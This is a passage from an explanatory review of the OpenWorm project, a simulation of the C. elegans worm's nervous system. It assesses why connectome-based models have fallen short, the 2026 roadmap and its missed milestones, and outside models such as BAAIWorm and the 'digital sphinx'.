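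Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. As expected, neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, but many directly connected pairs passed an equally strict test for having no response. In other pairs, the response varied from one trial to the next, sometimes in sign.

Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment to see what responses they could predict from the wiring. They took connection strengths from the connectome and signs from the genes active in each neuron, and let signals travel along every path through the network. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs the agreement was poor. R² was below 0, which means the predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

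Wrong strengths and signs could have caused this, so the team used a program to choose the values that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing neuropeptides and other molecules that drift to cells elsewhere. When the team activated a neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing connections, three types of neuron responded that, according to the wiring, should not have. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, those responses were weaker or absent. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better overall.

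Biologists already knew that neuropeptides gradually change how excitable neurons are. Randi and colleagues report that neuropeptides can also carry signals in less than a second, much as an ordinary neurotransmitter does. This is a problem for OpenWorm because c302's equation for a neuron has no term for such signals, even though PyOpenWorm already stored data on which neurons release neuropeptides and which have receptors for them.

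The experiment has limits. The altered worms crawl at about 0.02 millimetres per second, while ordinary worms average 0.15, so their neurons may not behave quite normally. The measurements also combine all the routes between two neurons and do not give the strength of any single synapse. The model that failed was not c302, and Randi and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions, such as those about timing, could partly explain its failure. But it had much the same components as c302, so there is little reason to think c302 would have done much better.

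The connectome is still useful. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, the worm biologist Cornelia Bargmann says that she and her colleagues consult the wiring diagrams for every experiment and use them to generate hypotheses. She credits the connectome with much of what biologists know about the worm's rapid behaviours. But finding out which neurons to study takes much less information than predicting what all of them will do.

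### OpenWorm's reply

Larson had answered the objection in 2011, in the same post by Kaufman. He called the signs of the synapses "known unknowns", which modellers could estimate until someone measured them. He argued that a simulation would make the gaps clearer, and experimenters could then collect the data it most needed. At the time, they were collecting data without any such common purpose.

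OpenWorm has kept to this position. Its *Project Background* acknowledges that modellers normally try to use as few free parameters as possible, and that some people cite the worm's large number as a reason not to simulate it at all. The project's answer is to generate many versions of a model with slightly different parameters and measure which give good results. In its answers to common questions, OpenWorm adds that the model must then make predictions that experimenters can test. It expects several different sets of parameters to work and wants to find the whole range of them. The plan was to begin with a single muscle cell, for which electrical recordings existed, add the six motor neurons that connect to it, and work outwards. The project used genetic algorithms to tune models of the muscle cell, but OpenWorm's page on this work lists a need for recordings from more cells.

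Fitting is a respectable method, and later modellers of the worm have relied on it. *Optimization of connectome weights for a neural network model* reports that a model with connection strengths taken directly from anatomy did not reproduce behaviour from neural activity, so the paper had the model learn the strengths it needed to crawl both forwards and backwards. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) goes on to do the kind of check that OpenWorm asks for, stimulating its simulated neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with those that Randi and colleagues had measured.

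But fitting can go wrong in two ways. The model may lack something important that no choice of strengths can make up for, which is probably why the fit at Princeton was poor. Or the data may be too weak to identify the right parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed neurons often have this problem, and that modellers need experiments that deliberately activate or silence particular cells. OpenWorm had hoped to infer its neurons' parameters from calcium imaging of many neurons, but didn't mention stimulation. Larson's reply therefore seems right that building a framework early was valuable, but too confident about how easily missing details could be added later. The project has at least acted on his principle, since OpenWorm's *Randi et al. 2023* lists the Princeton measurements among the datasets it has incorporated.

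### Later verdicts on the project

Dalrymple had been 99.8% confident that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by the start of 2020. A user of the discussion forum LessWrong later looked into what had happened and published *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (niconiconi, 2021). Dalrymple had left his own project in 2012. The post's assessment of OpenWorm relied on a 2015 CNN interview in which Larson said the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be.

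The author soon added three updates. One included Kaufman's 2014 explanation and Dalrymple's remark that, with a million dollars at the start, he would not have had to cancel when he did. Another cited a talk in which Dalrymple attributed the failure to technical constraints. The last pointed to comments from Dalrymple and others, who said that the field had been short of people and money but that things were improving. The author later admitted that the original research was incomplete because it had missed two relevant posts on LessWrong itself.

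One reader of *Whole Brain Emulation* objected in a comment that there had been some progress, though very little. For example, a simple simulated worm at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had reversed when it bumped into walls, with connection strengths set by the number of synapses. Another reader pointed out that the post did not distinguish simulating a worm from uploading one, which requires reading the strengths from an individual animal. The post's verdict of no progress holds for uploading, which nobody had come close to, but it is unfair to OpenWorm's software. By 2018 the project had a detailed body and a way to drive it from simulated neurons. Dalrymple wrote that he had found no publication that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he considered necessary. Randi and colleagues published one two years later.

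A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk reached a similar verdict and gave a clearer reason. It argued that OpenWorm had made no substantial progress in ten years towards a truly scientific simulation of the whole brain, because the data were not available. Patch clamping was too slow, and faster methods either did not exist in 2013 or were not ready for practical use. This fits what Sarma and colleagues had said about ion channels. The essay's author is building a new simulation of the worm with recent microscopes and machine learning, and so has a stake in the matter, but the explanation does not depend on whether that project succeeds.

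The essay calls for recordings from thousands of worms, because the same neuron can differ in size and electrical properties between animals. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) describes the existing datasets as too small for a model of the whole worm, and adds that they come from different worms. More data will not automatically solve the problem, because combining animals is risky, as one of the LessWrong commenters explained, citing a study of single neurons. Suppose that some neurons of a given type have many channels of kind A and few of kind B, that others have the reverse, and that both versions behave alike. A model with the average number of each may behave like neither. Datasets that record both the wiring and the activity of the same individual would avoid this, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as exceptionally rare in any species.

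## The paper's roadmap and where each item stood in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues planned both scientific and engineering work. For the scientific part, they wanted to model one behaviour, tap withdrawal, in which a crawling worm backs up when someone taps its dish and then moves forwards again. Once the model could do this, they wanted to alter it to mimic known mutations and see whether it then behaved like the mutant worms. The engineering part was to finish the shared software so that researchers could use it. OpenWorm had completed neither part by late 2026, although other groups had achieved some of the scientific goal.

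### The reflex and what it requires

Tap withdrawal was a sensible choice because biologists had already traced its circuit. Martin Chalfie and colleagues described it in 1985, and Catharine Rankin's group refined that description in 1996. OpenWorm's *DD019* (2026), a design document for simulating the reflex, describes two competing pathways. Each runs from touch neurons, which sense pressure on the skin, to command neurons, which set the worm's direction, and then to motor neurons.

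| | Touch near the head | Touch near the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Touch neurons | ALM, AVM | PLM |
| Command neurons | AVD, AVA | PVC, AVB |
| Motor neurons | A-type (DA, VA) | B-type (DB, VB) |
| Muscle wave | Tail to head | Head to tail |
| Movement | Backwards | Forwards |

A tap shakes the whole dish and so excites both pathways. The head pathway is stronger, so the worm usually reverses, starting within 300 to 800 milliseconds. Worms ignore touches and taps while they are turning.

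Sarma and colleagues wrote that they would first need motor neurons that could drive crawling in both directions; the 2018 circuit drove only forward crawling. The simulation needed a closed loop, so that a disturbance of the body could reach the neurons, and a network that could turn the disturbance into a change of direction. They also wanted validation tests at several scales and optimisation programs to fill in the free parameters.

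The 1996 group had already written some equations for the neurons in this circuit. In *Model checking tap withdrawal in c. Elegans*, Islam, De Francisco and colleagues (2015) applied formal verification, a technique that puts bounds on every state a system can reach from a given range of starting conditions, to those equations. OpenWorm's harder task was to connect such a circuit to a physical body at both ends.

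### How far OpenWorm got with the reflex

c302 already includes a tap withdrawal circuit, with more than 130 connection signs and 60 gap junction strengths set by hand. But its touch neurons receive no input, and artificial sine waves drive its forward motor neurons. A note at the top of the code warns that the circuit "does not produce the correct behavior". OpenWorm lists five missing parts: a simulated tap, a way to measure strain in the skin, a model of the channel that converts strain into current, a return path from body to neurons, and command neurons that actually choose the direction.

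The proposed channel model is based on MEC-4, a protein in the worm's touch neurons. With the sign chosen, as before, so that a positive current raises the voltage, its equations are

I = g · m · h · (E − V)

m = 1 / (1 + exp((0.05 − x)/0.015))

Here x is the strain at the neuron, g is 20 nS and E is +10 mV. The fraction m rises with strain and reaches one half when x is 0.05, which corresponds to a dent of one or two micrometres. The other fraction, h, falls over about 100 milliseconds if the strain persists, so the neuron responds mainly to changes in pressure.

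The draft code for x has a serious flaw, though a first test run would expose it. The code takes the distance that nearby particles of the body wall have moved since the start of the run and divides it by the typical spacing between particles, about 0.03 millimetres. That would work for a worm held in place, but when a worm crawls, all its particles move with it. At 0.15 millimetres per second, crawling alone would half-open the channels in about 10 milliseconds. As x kept growing, h would fall towards zero, and the neurons would probably not respond to a tap at the default time, five seconds into the run. Subtracting the distance the worm has crawled should fix this, and its ordinary bending may need to be subtracted too.

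OpenWorm has at least set clear criteria for success. The simulated worm must start to reverse within one second of the tap, travel back at least one body length and resume forward crawling within 10 seconds. It must move backwards when touched near the head and forwards when touched near the tail, and the simulation must stay stable for 30 seconds. The team rejected the shortcut of injecting current into the touch neurons whenever a tap occurs, because the stimulus would then not come from the body.

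For motor control, OpenWorm hopes to borrow from CE_locomotion, a model by Erick Olivares, Randall Beer and colleagues. It includes receptors that sense the body's stretch, and a single circuit produces both forward and backward crawling. An evolutionary search found the model's parameters, so it shows that this kind of circuit can work but doesn't show that the worm's own circuit has those values.

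### The 2026 plan

OpenWorm (2026) set out a new roadmap on 19 February 2026, with ten phases numbered from 0. Phase 0 is the existing simulation, which still has identical neurons and one-way signals. The next six phases are:

| Phase | Main planned result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation that anyone can build and validate with standard commands | Mid-June 2026 |
| 2 | Computer predictions of how ion channels behave | Late June 2026 |
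| 3 | 128 distinct classes of neuron | September 2026 |
| 4 | Tap withdrawal and neuropeptide signalling | December 2026 |
| 5 | Working throat, intestine and egg-laying organs | June 2027 |
| 6 | All 959 somatic cells, viewable in a web browser | None |

In early December 2026, OpenWorm still listed phases 1, 2 and 4 as proposed and phase 3 as ready to start once phase 1 was complete. Its documentation contained no sign that it had met any of the 2026 milestones. Tap withdrawal depended on phase 3, which depended on phase 1, so OpenWorm was almost certain to miss the December target.

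The roadmap was awaiting a founder's approval. It gave targets for milestones but committed to no calendar dates for whole phases. Phase 1 was estimated at only 133 hours of work, but none of its five parts had a named owner. As in 2018, OpenWorm was waiting for volunteers to lead them.

OpenWorm still intends to mimic mutants, as part of phase 4, by removing particular neuropeptides from the model. It aims to reproduce the changed behaviour of at least three mutants to within 30% of the measurements. For now this is also only a plan.

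### Did the 2018 worm move within 15% of real ones?

OpenWorm describes phase 0 as an achieved milestone and credits it to the 2018 overview and the c302 article. It says the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency were within 15% of those of normal worms, as measured by William Schafer's laboratory. If true, this would be the numerical comparison missing from the 2018 overview.

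It is probably not true of the complete simulation. The same milestone consists of a 15-millisecond run. A worm crawling at 0.15 millimetres per second covers about two micrometres in that time and completes less than 1% of one bending wave, which is too little to measure a wave frequency. Longer runs are possible, and OpenWorm's website has a film of a five-second one. But according to the 2026 roadmap, the software for analysing movement is broken, and the scripts for extracting the worm's path and comparing it with real worms are missing.

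The c302 article does not contain the evidence either, because its crawling result is a pattern of muscle activity. The article on the body is a more likely source, but its worm moved without simulated neurons, and even then its fastest swimming was about 40% above the real average.

OpenWorm's design document for the neural model gives 15% as the criterion for success, to be checked with scripts that are still "to be created". Most likely, someone reported this target as if it were a result. Other figures in the roadmap are also unreliable. For example, the title of the June 2027 milestone gives 433 cells, but the running total for that phase is 514.

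### The engineering half

Sarma and colleagues planned to finish ChannelWorm's ion channel models, extend PyOpenWorm to store simulation results and their origins, and expand the automated checks on models. They also wanted a program to find relevant new publications.

OpenWorm did not finish the channel models, the most important of these items, and has changed its approach. For each of 128 classes of neuron, it now plans to look up which ion channel genes are active and estimate from this how much of each channel the cell has. It would calibrate these estimates using electrical recordings from about 20 neurons. Gene activity is an indirect guide to the number of working channels in a membrane, and OpenWorm acknowledges that relying on it is the riskiest part of the plan. If this fails, OpenWorm would use machine learning to predict channel behaviour from protein structure.

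The test for the new neurons also needs tightening. OpenWorm wants to compare the correlations between simulated neurons with the Princeton measurements and improve the match by at least 20%, for example from 0.30 to 0.36. But the same phase requires a score of at least 0.5 before code changes are accepted, so the neurons could meet the first requirement and fail the second.

The latest release OpenWorm lists for PyOpenWorm, now called owmeta, dates from October 2020. Phase 1 includes reviving it, and one criterion is that it installs and returns the worm's 302 neurons. Storing results in a standard format is a task for phase 3. OpenWorm's *Projects Overview* lists data collection, movement analysis and the optimisation engine among its less active projects. At the end of May 2026, OpenWorm's *DD011 Simulation Stack Architecture* still listed a quick automated test for contributors as "to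 be created", about two weeks before the test's target date.

In 2019 Martina Nicoletti and colleagues published models of two of the worm's neurons, AWCon, which detects smells, and RMD, a motor neuron in the head. The models include the separate ion currents behind each cell's electrical activity, and OpenWorm has converted them to NeuroML. ChannelWorm was meant to produce models of this kind. *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons*, a later article, extends the work to more cells and notes that simulations of whole networks still use simplified neurons. The default model in c302 still does too.

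The wiring data have improved more. In 2018, c302 offered two versions of the connectome. It can now build a network from any connectome in the *C. elegans* Connectome Toolbox, which offers over 30 datasets. OpenWorm also updated c302 and Sibernetic in its downloadable package and added automated tests that the package builds correctly. According to OpenWorm's project history, its May 2024 newsletter reported this update. The tests check the software, not its biological accuracy, and OpenWorm still warns on its *Downloads* page that the whole virtual worm is not available to download.

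The current plans do not include an automatic search for new publications. The closest equivalent is a prototype that uses language models to help constrain and validate models of the worm.

### c302 on a brain-inspired chip

Because c302 writes its models in a standard format, other groups can run them on different hardware. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) moved a c302 network of all 302 neurons onto Loihi 2, an Intel research chip built for spiking neural networks. They stimulated the two PLM neurons, which sense touch near the tail, for 300 milliseconds of simulated time.

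The chip finished in 0.026 seconds, about 12 times faster than real time. The NEURON simulator took 31 seconds on a small, low-power computer and used over 2,000 times as much energy. A more powerful computer might have narrowed the speed gap.

The two simulations matched only moderately. Eighteen neurons became active on the chip and 13 in NEURON, and only the two stimulated neurons spiked in either. The active neurons' voltages had an average correlation of 0.43. For the PLM pair simulated alone, the correlation was slightly negative because the peaks came at different times.

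Rosen and colleagues' result is more about computing than about worms, since they used c302's simplest neurons and left out the muscles and body. Fast runs could eventually help with fitting parameters, but they would help less with tap withdrawal, where the simulation must also calculate the body's movement.

### BAAIWorm and other outside models

Other groups were the first to build the closed loop that OpenWorm planned in 2018. BAAIWorm, by Zhao and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Computational Science* on 16 December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. BAAIWorm has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments that follow the cell's real shape, and a soft body in a three-dimensional environment. The neurons move the body and are affected by what it encounters. The simulated worm zigzags towards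 an attractive target, much as real worms do.

The cell shapes and wiring come from measurements, but Zhao and colleagues used recordings of activity across the worm's brain to fit the strengths of the synapses. They did this by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce an error. Such a fit can give the wrong synapse strengths, because two neurons may be active together either when one excites the other or when a third excites both.

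BAAIWorm goes well beyond the 2018 simulation in closing the loop and in the detail of its neurons. However, it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and it simulates steering towards a target rather than tap withdrawal. OpenWorm now plans to use BAAIWorm's ion channel files and its method of fitting synapses.

Another outside model comes closer to simulating the tap reflex. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, describes modWorm, which combines the complete connectome with models of the muscles, body posture and feedback from the environment. Its simulated worm moves forwards or backwards in response to stimulated neurons or external forces. The model meets several of the prerequisites that Sarma and colleagues listed, but responding to a push on the body falls short of reproducing the response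 to a tap on the dish, with the right timing and recovery.

*From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, suggests that a model combining brain, body and environment can replace some time-consuming experiments on live worms. Replacing them would require confidence that the model behaves correctly for the right reasons, and realistic movement is weak evidence of that.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

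A 2026 study called the "digital sphinx" shows why. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton, Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's connectome, and a separate artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for better performance.

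The fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so nothing in a worm's wiring could specify how a fly's six legs should step. The trained network must have learned to produce the walking from whatever signals the worm's neurons gave it. A viewer who saw only the fly and was told that a connectome controlled it could easily have credited the connectome with the walking.

The wiring may still matter. A film of a walking fly can't show whether it does, but one useful check is to scramble the connections and train the system again. In a different simulation, a controller wired like a fly's own brain learned to move a fly body with less training and smaller errors than controllers with rewired or random connections, which is evidence that the wiring helps.

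The problem applies to worm models to different degrees. OpenWorm's 2018 crawling circuit had no trained network between neurons and muscles, though it relied on a rhythm that the modellers supplied. For future versions, OpenWorm's rule allows machine learning only "at boundaries" of the model and never as a replacement for its biological core. The rule is not enough to prevent the problem, because the digital sphinx has its trained network at one of those boundaries, between neurons and muscles.

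The planned mutant simulations would test the model better than matching normal movement would, provided that the modellers fix every parameter first. They could then delete a neuron or alter a channel and predict the result without further fitting.
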